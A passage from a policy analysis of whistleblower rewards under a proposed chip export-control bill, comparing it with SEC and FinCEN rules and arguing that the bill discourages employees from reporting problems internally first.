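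Business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce opposed the SEC's rules, arguing that rewards would lead employees to bypass companies' own compliance departments. The objection matters for chips because a compliance officer can stop a shipment in an afternoon, while BIS may take weeks. The SEC's experience suggests that most employees do not bypass them. Among people who had won awards by 2016 for reporting their current or former employer, about 80 percent had first raised the problem internally or understood that their supervisors or compliance staff already knew of it. The SEC can increase an award if the employee used internal channels and reduce it if the employee interfered with them. It made no reductions for interference in 2025.

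FinCEN has proposed a stricter approach that would make compliance staff, auditors and senior managers wait 120 days before sending it a tip. After an employee's report, the Justice Department gives a company the same 120 days to confess and remain eligible to avoid prosecution. That policy also covers criminal export cases. The law firm Paul, Weiss calls the result a race to report, but notes that a company may not know it is in one because the whistleblower's report is confidential.

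The chip bill does less than the SEC's programme to encourage employees to report problems to their employers. None of the four factors for setting an award in the Senate-passed text gives credit for internal reporting, and an employee who warns her manager before she tells BIS risks both her legal protection and her award. The SEC's reassuring figures come from a programme whose rules favour internal reporting, so they may not hold under the chip bill, which discourages it. BIS could partly fix this by announcing that it will treat an early internal warning as evidence of timely and useful help, but only Congress can extend the protection against dismissal to internal warnings.
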